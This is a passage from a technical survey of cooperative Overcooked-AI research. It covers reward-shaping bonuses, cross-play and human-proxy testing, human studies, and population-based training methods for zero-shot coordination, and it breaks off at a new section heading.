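- A training curve that includes shrinking bonuses can fall while play stays the same. At 13 soups per episode, it would drop from 481 to 260.
- In code, a wrapper may add the bonuses to the reward it returns, as the tutorial's does. Adding up those rewards gives a shaped score even if the researcher meant to report the plain one.

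A score with a round number of points per soup may still include bonuses for intermediate steps, so it isn't necessarily sparse. In *VS-Bench* (2025), one delivered soup is worth 20 points, as in the original game, but only 10 are for the delivery. The team gets 2 points for each onion put in the pot, 2 for picking up a dish at a useful time and 2 for scooping the soup. A pair can therefore score 20 by delivering one soup, or by scooping two and delivering neither. The benchmark then rescales scores relative to those of random and optimal play, which further obscures the difference. The number of deliveries per episode would distinguish the two cases.

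Including bonuses in the score can also change which method looks best. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, list scores with bonuses (shaped) and without them (sparse) for four ways of choosing training bonuses. On the layout Random0_Medium, the bonuses chosen by a language model led to the highest shaped score of the four, 146.1, but the lowest sparse score, 47.1. The highest sparse score was 59.3.

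### How bonuses shape conventions

Bonuses affect how the cooks divide the work as well as how quickly they learn. A cook who earns a lot for onions and little for dishes has a reason to keep filling pots and leave the serving to the partner. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) uses this effect deliberately. Both agents earn 1 point for each delivered dish, and each has its own additional rewards for putting onions in pots, plating soup and delivering it. During training, the weights of these rewards vary at random and can be negative, and the agent is told what they are. A person can then set each weight to "Discourage", "Neutral" or "Encourage" to choose which jobs the agent prefers.

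*CooT* (2025) tests its agent with partners whose habits come from unusual rewards. In Coordination Ring, one partner had lost points in training for staying on the same tile, another had gained points for it, and a third had received a large penalty for taking dishes from the dispenser. The agent learned from its recent games with a partner. After a sudden switch to one of the other partners, it took one to six episodes to recover, with an average of 3.67.

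Powell and colleagues asked what happens when two teams want the same deliveries but have trained their agents with different bonuses. They varied six weights between 0 and 10: the three usual bonuses and the three for being near a dispenser, pot or soup. They chose ten sets of weights in each of four ways:

- drawing every weight at random
- spreading the weights evenly over the whole range, which they call a stratified grid
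- asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 for varied and promising sets, given the results of 41 earlier ones
- training a small network on the same 41 results to predict the sparse score, then using it to pick from 1,000 random sets.

For each set of weights, Powell and colleagues trained a varied population of agents and one further agent that learned to play with all of them. The ten resulting agents played as an ensemble. At every timestep each one voted for an action, and the cook took the most popular. The baseline was a single agent trained in the same way with standard bonuses. They also tested an ensemble of ten such baseline agents, so the effect of voting can be separated from that of the bonuses. The single agent and both ensembles played with partners trained on randomly drawn weights.

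| Layout | One baseline agent | Ten baseline agents | Ten agents, best set of bonuses | Share of the gain from voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 (Counter Circuit) | 20.6 | 67.4 | 131.4 | 42% |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 36.2 | 59.3 | 48% |
| Unident_S (Asymmetric Advantages) | 22.5 | 35.8 | 78.5 | 24% |

On Random3, the sparse score rose by 110.8 points. Using ten agents with identical bonuses accounts for 46.8 of those points, and changing the bonuses adds the other 64. The ensemble scores 59% to 227% higher than the single agent. Powell and colleagues report an improvement of 40–70%, but that is roughly how far the single agent's score falls below the ensemble's.

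It is less clear that *varied* bonuses produced the remaining gain. The prediction network selected the least varied weights and still had the best sparse score in two of the three layouts. Its bonuses averaged 9.6 for an ingredient in the pot, 9.5 for a dish and 9.7 for scooping soup, about two to three times the usual values, so its agents may simply have learned to cook better. An ensemble of ten agents all using the same good set of large bonuses would test this.

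The experiment also doesn't show that the difference in bonuses caused the baseline's failure. Agents trained with identical bonuses can also coordinate poorly if they come from separate training runs. A direct test would pair the baseline agent with two groups of partners, one trained with the baseline's bonuses and one with different bonuses. The partners' self-play scores would also help, since a partner that earned points for standing near a pot may play poorly with anyone.

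Some details of the set-up are odd:

- The paper describes chopping, order deadlines and bonuses for early delivery, which aren't part of the original Overcooked-AI.
- It gives the length of each test run as 40,000 timesteps. At that length, a score of 131.4 would mean about one soup every 6,000 timesteps. The scores look more like averages for episodes of 400 timesteps, 100 of which make up 40,000.
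- On Random3, the best method has a shaped score of 107.4 and a sparse score of 131.4. By the paper's own formula, the shaped reward is the sparse reward plus bonuses with weights of zero or more, so it shouldn't be lower. The "shaped" scores may be the bonuses alone.
- The test partners' weights come from the same range as those of the new agents, and one of the four methods draws them in the same way. The test therefore favours the new methods over a baseline that has only met the standard bonuses. It can't explain why purely random weights did much worse than the stratified grid on Random3, with 85.6 points against 131.4.

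These problems make the individual scores hard to compare with those in other papers. The comparison between the two ensembles is more reliable because they played under the same conditions and differ only in their bonuses.

### When the right ingredient depends on the recipe

The usual 3-point bonus for adding an ingredient to a pot rewards progress in the original kitchens, where any onion added is a step towards a soup. When a kitchen has several recipes, the bonus can also reward a mistake. In Distant Tomato, for example, an agent would still earn it for ruining its partner's tomato soup with an onion.

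Yu and colleagues therefore distinguish several kinds of placement by how each affects the value of the best order the pot can still fill. An optimal placement leaves that value unchanged. A catastrophic placement reduces it to zero, like the onion in the tomato soup. Any placement after that is useless. A researcher can then reward optimal placements and give no reward, or a penalty, for the others.

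The bonuses in OvercookedV2 also depend on the recipe, which matters more because Gessler and colleagues set a 20-point penalty for a wrong soup. If the usual bonuses applied to any ingredient, then at full weight a right soup would be worth 37 points and a wrong one −3. A cook guessing between two recipes would average 17 points per soup, all from bonuses, because the delivery reward and penalty would cancel out. A cook who hadn't learned to find out the recipe would therefore have no incentive to deliver the soup.

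Recipe-dependent bonuses give the agents a reason to use the right ingredients before they have learned to deliver. They also make the choice between shared and individual bonuses more important. If both cooks receive the bonus, the cook who knows the recipe gets a reward soon after sending a signal that the partner understands. If only the cook at the pot receives it, the informed cook gets no reward until the delivery. The bonuses don't reveal the recipe during a game, as long as the agents can't observe their own reward.

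The penalties for wrong deliveries and for pressing the recipe button are part of the game's score. They should stay the same size as the bonuses shrink, and they count in testing.

### Letting a program design the bonuses

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* uses a model that processes images and text to help construct the potential for tasks with sparse rewards. Shaping with a potential doesn't change which policy is best, even if the potential changes during training, so the program can keep improving it. A poor potential may still slow learning.

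Urgun and Gungor instead have a language model write the bonuses as computer code, and they tested this on four Overcooked-AI layouts. Their method repeats four steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the task and the results of earlier attempts, and writes several reward programs.
2. An automatic check rejects programs that crash, behave unpredictably or produce unlimited rewards.
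3. A new team of agents trains from scratch with each remaining program.
4. The method ranks the programs by the sparse score alone and passes the results back to the language model.

The last step protects against exploitable bonuses, since a program that leads agents to collect points without delivering soup will rank low. The language model also receives measurements of how evenly the bonuses are split between the cooks and how closely the cooks' actions are related.

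Urgun and Gungor report that scores and deliveries improved over successive rounds, most in kitchens where the cooks depend on each other or get in each other's way. The method needs a full training run for every program it tries, which is practical in a game this small but would take a lot of compute in a slower one. It also keeps the bonus weight fixed throughout training instead of reducing it to zero.

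The ranking measures how well two agents that trained together play together, so a set of bonuses can rank first even if it leads them to a rigid convention that only they share. To find bonuses that help with unfamiliar partners, the method could rank programs by cross-play scores instead, but this would require training several teams for each program.

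## Testing an agent with partners it has never met

A score with an unfamiliar partner depends on the partner as well as the agent. Researchers mainly use six kinds of test partner, listed roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test partner | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | The agent can do the task with a partner that shares its habits. | Can it play with anybody else? |
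| Same method, another random seed | Its success doesn't depend on the accidents of one training run. | Can it cope with habits its own method never produces? |
| Agents from other methods | It can cope with some of those habits. | Do these partners resemble the ones it will meet? |
| Scripted cooks | It can handle one exactly known behaviour. | Can it handle anything else? |
| Human proxy | It can work with an imitation of recorded human play. | Can it work with people, who learn during the game? |
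| Real people | It can work with these people under these conditions. | What made the team succeed or fail? |

Whether scripted cooks or a human proxy take more work to create depends on the kitchen. *ZSC-Eval* rates scripted cooks as more work, and they do need new rules for each kitchen. A proxy takes little work in the five original kitchens because the recordings of human play are public, but a new kitchen needs new recordings.

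### Other runs of the same method

Suppose a researcher trains $S$ pairs from different random seeds. Let $J(i,j)$ be the average score when the first cook comes from run $i$ and the second from run $j$. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual formulas:

$$\text{SP}=\frac1S\sum_i J(i,i),\qquad \text{XP}=\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J(i,j).$$

The second sum contains both $J(i,j)$ and $J(j,i)$, so any two runs meet in both starting positions. Ten seeds give 90 such pairings.

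With few seeds, the test can miss incompatible conventions. Suppose each run in Coordination Ring settles on clockwise or counterclockwise with equal probability. Three runs have a one in four chance of all settling on the same direction, and the SP-XP gap would then be close to zero. With ten runs, the chance is about 0.2%.

Ten runs form 45 pairs, but each run appears in nine of them, so the 45 scores aren't independent. If some runs produce better cooks than others, treating the scores as independent makes the standard error about three times too small. Wolski and colleagues avoid this by using each run in only one pair when they estimate the error.

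The team also examined whether pairing agents trained from different seeds is enough to test zero-shot coordination. Its premise is that different people write their own code for an agreed method, so their programs may differ in many details. The team made 22 versions of other-play, varying features such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and trained each with eight seeds. Half the versions played too poorly to be useful. Among the other 11, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

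That supports the less demanding test, but only for other-play in Yokai, a different cooperative game. The same team wrote all the versions, so they probably differ less than programs written by strangers would.

### Agents from other methods

A method can pass the seed test if its agents learn the same habit in every run. If they all walk clockwise, cross-play scores match self-play scores, but a partner who walks the other way could still stop the team. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) therefore adds 40 partners from four self-play methods that weren't designed for playing with strangers. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) calls the seed test "intra-algorithm cross-play" and the test with partners from other methods "inter-algorithm cross-play". In papers that use only the term "cross-play",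 it usually refers to the seed test.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports both. For the second, it pairs each agent with partners trained by the other methods and leaves same-method pairs out of the average. It excludes one method because its agents use an incompatible encoding of the kitchen.

A shared set of test partners can still favour one method. Fictitious co-play trains its agent with self-play partners, so a test with self-play partners favours it. *ZSC-Eval* warns about this overlap, but it also warns that removing the overlapping partners may make the comparison unfair, since the methods might no longer face the same test.

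The toolkit trains new partners specifically for testing. Each gets extra rewards or penalties for particular events, which give it a habit. For each partner, the toolkit also trains a best response, an agent that tries to score as highly as possible with that partner. It then selects partners whose best responses differ, because two partners can behave differently and still need the same thing from a teammate. If two partners' best responses have similarity $c$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the diversity measure is $1-c^2$.

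The best responses also provide a fairer scale for comparing an agent's scores with different partners. Suppose an agent scores 40 with a weak partner and 100 with a strong one, while the best responses score 50 and 200. The agent reaches 80% of the best response's score with the weak partner but only 50% with the strong one. *ZSC-Eval* calls this ratio best-response proximity. The ratio can exceed 1 because the best response is a trained agent and may not be the best possible.

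*CooT* uses this measure with 10 test partners in most kitchens, and its agent plays 50 consecutive games with each. The agent remembers earlier games, so only the first game with each partner tests zero-shot coordination. The agent has never met the test partners, but they come from the same kind of reward-based training as the partners in its training data.

### Scripted cooks and language models

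A script lets the researcher change one of a partner's habits and keep everything else the same. In Coordination Ring, for instance, two scripted cooks could differ only in the direction they walk. The difference between an agent's scores with the two cooks would show how much the agent depends on its partner's direction. Yu and colleagues exposed a weakness in the same way with a cook who uses only tomatoes.

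Scripted partners are much less useful as substitutes for people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) scripted two human-like partners for a simple game in which both players move along a line. They considered scripting such partners infeasible for Overcooked because people behave unpredictably and adapt to their partners.

Sheng and Paleja instead instructed a language model, GPT-5-mini, to play as an agreeable, extraverted or neurotic partner. They expected behaviour such as helpful handoffs, taking the initiative or cautious waiting. This produces varied partners without a script for each one. It doesn't show that agreeable or neurotic people would play that way. Showing that would require a comparison with recorded human games.

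### Settings to fix before testing

**Starting positions.** Every pair should play from both sides, with separate scores in kitchens where the sides are unequal, such as Asymmetric Advantages.

Playing more games with the same pair reduces the effect of chance within those games, but measuring how much the result varies between training runs requires more seeds. Carroll and colleagues averaged 100 games and used five seeds, while *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* used ten.

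If every episode starts from the same state, an agent can succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of actions, as explained in the section on what agents see. Random starts prevent this, but they also put an agent trained from a fixed start in unfamiliar situations, so it is best to report results for both.

During a test, the agent can sample each action from its policy's probabilities or always take the most likely one. If both cooks always take the most likely action from a fixed start in the original game, every game is identical, so running 100 games gives no more information than running one. Two such cooks can also get stuck if neither has memory, because once they return to an earlier state, they repeat the same moves until time runs out.

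Sampling avoids both problems but adds some random mistakes. For a human proxy, it also preserves variety. If people went left 60% of the time in some situation and right 40%, a proxy that takes the most likely action would always go left.

In *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict an agent's moves. When they collected games for training, they varied the players' roles and whether the partner acted deterministically. A test with new partners can use the same combinations.

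Some training runs fail. Hu and colleagues reported cross-play scores both with all runs and without the worst one, so readers can see how much a single failure affects the results. Researchers should set a rule for dropping runs before anyone sees the cross-play scores.

### The 2019 study: two models of human play

Carroll and colleagues used several of these partners and reported many of the details, which makes their study a good example. They first recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to play with each other. This produced about 16 usable games per kitchen, each about 1,200 timesteps long.

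The games for each kitchen were randomly divided into two halves, and a separate behaviour-cloned model was trained on each. One model served as a partner in training, and the other, the human proxy, was kept for testing. An agent trained with the first model therefore had not encountered the second or the games used to train it.

Each joint game gave two records, one per player, so each model had about 18,000 actions. The team used 85% of them for training and the rest for checking. They trained five versions of each model from different seeds and chose one of each by hand, preferring a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training model. They reasoned that a copy usually plays worse than the people it imitates, so the better player should stand in for real people.

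The split prevents an agent from memorising its test partner, but the two models are still very similar. Both learned from people recruited in the same way, and both used the same short description of the kitchen and the same type of network. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the training model is probably closer to the proxy than to a real person. Any agent trained with a human model therefore faces an easier test with the proxy than with people.

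### The agents and their training

| Agent | How it was made |
|---|---|
| Self-play | PPO, playing with itself |
| Population-based training | PPO, playing with a group of three agents |
| Joint planner | Plans the best moves for both cooks |
| Behaviour cloning | The training model of human play, used directly as the agent |
| PPO with the human model | PPO, playing with the training model |
| Planner with the human model | Plans its own moves around the training model's predicted moves |

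The joint planner works out a plan for both cooks, takes only its first step, observes what the partner did, and plans again. It can recover when the partner does something unexpected, but it always plans as if the partner will follow the best plan from then on.

In most kitchens, PPO with the human model began training in self-play, because agents that trained with the human model from the start often left all the work to it. This is plausible because an untrained agent mostly gets in a competent partner's way, so keeping clear improves the result immediately. In self-play the agent has no competent partner to rely on, so it has to learn to cook.

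The team therefore began with self-play only and gradually replaced it with games alongside the human model. The table gives the timing in millions of timesteps.

| Layout | Self-play only until | Human model only from |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 0.5 | 3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 1 | 7 |
| Coordination Ring | 2 | 6 |
| Forced Coordination | no self-play | the start |
| Counter Circuit | 1 | 4 |

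At 1.75 million timesteps in Cramped Room, for example, half the games were self-play. Forced Coordination didn't need this because neither cook can score there alone.

### Results with the proxy

The self-play and population-based agents scored very well when paired with agents of the same type, but they struggled to match even the behaviour-cloned agent when paired with the human proxy. The PPO agent trained with the human model did better than both.

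A low score with the proxy could simply mean that the proxy is a poor cook. To check this, Carroll and colleagues trained another PPO agent with the proxy itself and called its score the "gold standard". It estimates how much a well-prepared agent can achieve with this particular partner. The drop from self-play then has two parts:

$$J_{\text{self}}-J_{\text{proxy}}=(J_{\text{self}}-J_{\text{gold}})+(J_{\text{gold}}-J_{\text{proxy}}).$$

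The first part reflects the partner's limits, and the second reflects how poorly the agent fits that partner. Suppose an agent scores 200 in self-play and 90 with the proxy, and the gold standard is 150. Of the 110 points lost, 50 come from the proxy's limits and 60 from the poor fit. In the actual results, the self-play agents fell well short of the gold standard, so the proxy's limits don't explain their whole loss. PPO with the human model came closer, and its remaining shortfall reflects differences between the two human models.

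The gold standard comes from training, so it isn't a true maximum. In the Asymmetric Advantages result mentioned earlier, an agent paired with a human model outscored two self-play agents, which would make the first part of the sum negative.

The planners were practical in only two kitchens. Pairs of joint planners did better than pairs of self-play agents, but a joint planner paired with the proxy fell far below the gold standard. Much of the loss seemed to come from planning for a partner that moves as efficiently as possible, when human play is much slower.

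Planning with an exact model of the partner solved the problem. Planning with the training model and then playing with the proxy didn't, because the cooks often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game. Every player in the planning experiments always took its most likely action, to keep the computation manageable. The poor result may therefore reflect this choice more than the value of an approximate human model.

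### The test with real people

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played with only one kind of agent: self-play, population-based, or PPO with the human model. Everyone played all five kitchens in the same order, for 400 timesteps each.

Scores differed significantly among the three kinds of agent in the main analysis ($F(2,224)=6.49$, $p<.01$). In follow-up tests corrected for multiple comparisons, PPO with the human model scored significantly higher than self-play ($p=.01$) and population-based training ($p<.01$).

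These results exclude 41 games: 15 with population-based agents, 11 with self-play agents and 15 with the agent trained on human data. In some, the person did nothing or the game ended early. In many others, people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. Carroll and colleagues suspected that these participants, who knew their partner was an AI, were looking for situations in which it would fail.

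With the uncooperative games restored, the agent trained on human data still beat population-based training, but its advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance ($p=.06$). The overall result became $F(2,250)=4.10$. The second number in brackets rose by only 26, which suggests that the broken games stayed out. For a comparison of three groups, the $p$-value follows from

$$p=\left(1+\frac{2F}{d}\right)^{-d/2},$$

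where $d$ is that second number. This gives about .002 for the main analysis and .018 for the second one, for which the paper prints $p<.01$. The overall difference between agents is still significant at the usual .05 level, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

Excluding people who aren't trying to play can be justified, and the removals were spread fairly evenly across the agents. But a frustrating agent might cause people to stop cooperating, and removing those games would hide its failure. A study should therefore set its exclusion rules in advance and report scores with and without the excluded games.

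The analysis also treats each game as a separate data point, although each person played up to five. Someone who is good at the game will probably score well in several kitchens, so their scores aren't independent. With about 20 people per agent, the true uncertainty is probably larger than these $p$-values imply.

### Why people and the proxy gave different results

Training with a human model gave a smaller advantage with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn an agent's habits during the game and work around them. The proxy can't do this because its policy is fixed. Self-play agents have the most rigid habits, so they benefit most from a partner who adapts. Testing with the proxy therefore probably exaggerates their disadvantage.

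The weakness of the human models in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit also affects the test, because an agent may score well with the proxy by acting on wrong expectations it learned from the training model. Researchers who use these proxies should at least report each proxy's score when paired with a copy of itself, next to the human scores for the same kitchen.

Carroll and colleagues checked the models more directly by asking how well they predicted what people did in the games with agents. They used the cross-entropy loss,

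$$L=-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln q(a_t\mid s_t),$$

where $q(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person actually took. Guessing evenly among the six actions gives a loss of about 1.79. Being confident and wrong costs far more, up to 6.91 here because the team set a minimum probability of 0.001. The self-play and population-based agents were poor predictors of people, while both human models were decent. But a model can predict single actions well and still play a whole game badly, since one mistake can lead to a situation that wasn't in its data.

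A higher score doesn't make an imitation model a better proxy for people, because a good proxy also has to make the mistakes that people make, and as often. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) presents a newer imitation model as a stand-in for people. In Cramped Room, it scored 151.8 with a human proxy, against 115.8 for ordinary behaviour cloning, which shows only that it is the better teammate for that proxy.

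### How newer human studies differ

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* reports a 2026 study with 40 participants. Each played 60-second games with agents from seven methods in five kitchens, for a total of 35 games. They didn't know which method's agent they were playing with, and the order varied between participants.

| | 2019 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 40 |
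| Kinds of agent each person met | 1 | 7 |
| Games per person | 5 | 35 |
| Length of a game | 400 timesteps | 60 seconds |
| Measures of the team's play | score | score, collisions, rated fluency, counts of actions |

Because everyone played with every method, the study could compare each person's results across methods. A skilled player then raises the scores of all the agents instead of just one. But people also improve, get tired, and carry habits from one agent to the next. Varying the order spreads these effects across the methods but doesn't remove them.

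The short games are a weakness. For the agents whose actions the paper counts, the average was between 1.2 and 2.9 deliveries per game, so one soup more or less changes a score a lot. People and agents also have little time to adjust to each other, so the results are better evidence about first encounters than about longer partnerships.

### What other measures add to the score

Two teams can earn the same 40 points for different reasons. One may have kept colliding, while the other had an idle cook. The 2026 study divided collisions, meaning blocked attempts to move, by deliveries, which helps to identify teams that collide often. But this measure partly repeats the score, because a team with six collisions and one delivery gets a value of 6, while a team with six collisions and three deliveries gets 2. It is also undefined for a team that delivers nothing. Collisions per minute would separate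 collisions from the score.

Counting successful handovers in both directions can reveal differences that simpler counts miss. In the same study, agents trained by fictitious co-play and by state blocking passed items about equally often, 1.5 and 1.4 times per game. But the fictitious co-play agents received items only 0.8 times per game, compared with 2.2 for the state-blocking agents.

After each game, participants also rated the statement "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team" from 1 to 7. This rating, called coordination fluency in the study, reflects how the game felt to the person, including effort that doesn't show in the score, such as constantly stepping aside.

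*CooT*'s human study shows that agents with similar scores can get different ratings from their human partners. Its 36 participants played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents. A behaviour-cloned agent scored 51 points and one trained with a varied partner population scored 53, but their average ratings for collaboration were 2.0 and 3.4.

Participants' comments can help explain such differences. In Sarkar and colleagues' study of 25 people, participants complained that some agents blocked them or stood around the onions doing nothing. The study also compared the team scores with the scores a person achieved alone and with an expert human partner. Without the solo score, it is hard to tell whether an agent helped at all.

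*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* asked 73 people for separate ratings of adaptability, frustration and interference, which is more informative than one question about teamwork. Each participant played 200-timestep games with six kinds of agent. The paper compared the ratings within each person but analysed the scores as if they came from separate groups, which loses much of the benefit of having each person play with all six.

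The interface can also change the result. In Sheng and Paleja's study, people could practise as long as they liked beforehand, and the game advanced only after every player had chosen an action. This removes differences in reaction speed, so the score depends more on decisions, and it removes the slowness of human play that caused trouble for the 2019 planners. Wang and colleagues displayed an agent's predicted next moves, and teams performed better, so an agent tested with that display has an easier partner than one tested without it.

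Small studies also limit what a significance test can detect. In Sheng and Paleja's study, ten people each played alone with three kinds of agent. One comparison in the Pipeline kitchen gave $p=.0039$ after correction for two comparisons. That is the smallest value their test can produce with ten people, and it means all ten scored higher with the same agent. A smaller but real advantage could easily go undetected. In questionnaires, people reported trusting the machine teammates less than human ones, even though the teams scored well.

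## Why ad hoc teamwork research adopted it, and the training methods compared on it

Carroll and colleagues built Overcooked-AI to study how agents work with people. Ad hoc teamwork researchers later adopted it, as *ROTATE* (2025) notes. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* reports that more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination use Overcooked, but it gives no source or counting method, so the figure is only a rough guide. Other descriptions are consistent with wide use. Gessler and colleagues call the game one of the most popular benchmarks for coordination, and Sheng and Paleja call it a canonical testbed.

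### Why the game spread

Overcooked-AI suits ad hoc teamwork research because a researcher can run the replacement test that Stone and colleagues had proposed just by swapping one cook and counting the soups delivered.

The 2019 study also left an open problem. Its self-play agents scored far better with each other than with a human proxy, and a new method could try to narrow that gap in the same five kitchens.

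*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) points out that the cooks must divide the subtasks, so that they don't both fetch a dish for one soup, and must also avoid collisions. An observer can see both kinds of failure on the screen, and a program can count them.

Tests with people are easy to run because the game needs little explanation. For *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, participants read brief instructions and played in a web browser. Their 1,400 one-minute games took about 23 hours in all.

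Researchers can get first results without recruiting participants because the code and the 2019 recordings of human play are public. Both of these 2026 papers used those recordings for their human proxies. The drawback is that many "human proxy" scores in the field are based on the same few games, about 16 per kitchen.

Adoption was also helped by the speed of JaxMARL's version of the game, which runs many kitchens at once on a graphics processor. With 4,096 kitchens in parallel, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* reports about 30,000 timesteps per second on one processor. At that rate, 30 million timesteps take about 17 minutes. A self-play run of that length took about an hour and a half in the state-blocking experiments, which used 64 parallel kitchens and different hardware. Either speed makes it practical to train ten seeds of several methods. *ZSC-Eval* also saved researchers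 some of the work of building test partners.

### How it differs from Hanabi

Researchers in this field used Hanabi before Overcooked-AI existed and still do. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, call Hanabi a widely used coordination benchmark. *VS-Bench* includes both games and classifies them differently on three points, shown in the first three rows below.

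| | Hanabi | Original Overcooked-AI |
|---|---|---|
| What a player sees | the other players' cards, but not their own | the whole kitchen |
| Chance | a shuffled deck | none |
| Order of play | in turns | both at once |
| How a player can inform a partner | a limited supply of hints | actions in the kitchen |
| Typical failure | the partner misreads a hint | the cooks block each other or do the same job |

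Hanabi mainly tests whether players can infer what a hint means and what their partner knows. Overcooked-AI puts more weight on dividing work and timing movements around each other, so a method that does well in one game may do badly in the other.

Self-play can fail about as badly in Overcooked as in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents lost 89% of their score when they played with agents from other runs. In the state-blocking experiments, ordinary self-play agents lost 80% in Counter Circuit, 86% in Coordination Ring and 95% in Forced Coordination. But they lost only 26% in Cramped Room and almost nothing in Asymmetric Advantages, so the loss depends heavily on the kitchen.

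Overcooked-AI is more practical than Hanabi for research with people. Overcooked studies recruit players from general online marketplaces, whereas Hu and colleagues recruited their Hanabi players from a board-game club.

### Partners saved during training, and partners rewarded for variety

Most methods for preparing an agent for strangers have two stages. The researcher first creates $K$ practice partners, $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, and then trains a new agent $\pi$ to score well with them on average:

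$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}J(\pi,\pi_k).$$

The practice partners don't learn during the second stage. The methods differ mainly in where these partners come from.

Fictitious co-play (FCP), from 2021, takes its training partners from self-play. The researcher trains several pairs of agents from different random seeds and saves each pair at several points in training. Different seeds can lead to different conventions, and the early versions play like beginners. The state-blocking experiments used 30 partners, from ten pairs each saved after 10, 20 and 30 million timesteps.

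All these partners trained for the same score, though, so they may share a habit. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) found that its self-play partners mostly fetched onions, so the FCP agent that trained with them rarely had to. In tests with four scripted partners, the agent never put an onion in a pot.

Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP) adds a bonus for variety while the partners are learning. At each timestep, it averages the partners' action probabilities into $\bar\pi$ and adds the entropy of that average to the reward:

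$$r_t+\alpha H\bigl(\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr).$$

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose two partners stand with an onion in the bottom left corner of Coordination Ring. The entropy is zero if both always go up, and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if one always goes up and the other always goes right.

But the entropy is also 0.69 if each partner chooses between up and right by tossing a coin. For $N$ partners, the bonus mixes two things:

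$$H(\bar\pi)=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_j H(\pi_j)}_{\text{randomness within partners}}+\underbrace{\Bigl[H(\bar\pi)-\frac1N\sum_j H(\pi_j)\Bigr]}_{\text{differences between partners}}.$$

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* measured the second part, which is zero when all partners have the same action probabilities. Averaged over the five kitchens, MEP's partners scored 0.336, only slightly more than FCP's 0.309. In Forced Coordination, the two most similar MEP partners differed by 0.005, compared with 0.112 for FCP, so the bonus doesn't guarantee that every partner is different.

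MEP also changes the second stage by having the new agent play more often with the partners it does worst with, so it can't raise its average score by concentrating on the easy ones.

### Partners with hidden preferences

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), the method of Yu and colleagues, drops the assumption that partners care only about the score. It builds its partners in four steps:

1. The researcher lists events, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup.
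2. The program draws a random weight for each event. The partner's hidden reward is $R_w=\phi\cdot w$, where $\phi$ records which events have just happened and $w$ contains the weights.
3. It trains this partner together with a second cook who pursues the game's normal reward.
4. It compares how often each partner causes each event, and discards near duplicates.

The final agent then trains with the remaining partners on the game's normal reward. A partner with a high weight for tomatoes will keep cooking tomato soup even when onion soup is quicker, so the agent practices helping with a plan it wouldn't have chosen.

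Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward makes it part of an equilibrium, in which neither cook gains by changing policy. A hidden reward of zero everywhere satisfies this, because a cook who gains nothing from any action has no reason to change. The proof therefore gives little assurance that random weights will produce the habits real people have. It also doesn't cover partners who adapt, as people do.

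### Partners from a generative model

The methods described so far produce a limited set of partners, while GAMMA (2024) learns to generate new ones. It uses a variational autoencoder, in which one network compresses a recorded game into a few numbers and another uses those numbers to reproduce how the partner played. The state-blocking paper's version uses 16 numbers.

After training the networks, the researcher can draw new sets of numbers and turn each into a partner. Some partners may fall between two recorded styles, such as a cook who mostly serves but sometimes fetches onions. The quality of these partners depends on the recordings. If nobody in them passes an onion over a counter, the model has no examples of that behavior to learn from.

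### Many kitchens instead of many partners

Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), from 2025, trains agents by ordinary self-play but varies the kitchen. A program generates layouts by moving the onions, pots and serving hatches and rotating the map. A route that works in one kitchen may not exist in the next, so the agent can't rely on memorising it. The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge also tests agents in unfamiliar kitchens with unfamiliar partners. It generates its training kitchens by unsupervised environment design, in which a program adjusts the layouts to suit what the agent still has to learn.

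An agent can still pick up conventions this way. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* examined how a population of CEC agents acts in Counter Circuit when a cook holds an onion below the right-hand pot and faces left. Some tended to walk left, while others tended to turn towards the pot or use it.

The paper therefore combines both kinds of variety in a method called CECP. It trains six self-play agents across generated kitchens and saves copies of them at early, middle and late stages. A new agent then trains with these copies as partners, also across many kitchens, and learns to predict the next state of the game. Doing this well requires anticipating what its partner will do.

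In a simple game where two players must meet at one of two goals, CEC agents handled new goal positions well but did worse with new partners. When both the goal positions and the partners were new, they earned about half as much as CECP agents. In Overcooked, CECP had the best average cross-play score in the five original kitchens, although it hadn't trained in any of them and most of its competitors had trained separately in each. Removing the prediction task clearly lowered CECP's cross-play score.

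CECP also had the highest average score with people, in a test on Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. As an example of how it adapts, the paper describes a situation in Coordination Ring where the agent holds an onion that would complete the soup in the upper pot. The agent tends to use the nearer pot when its partner is well trained, but more often goes to finish the upper soup itself when its partner is a beginner.

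### Partners that avoid certain situations

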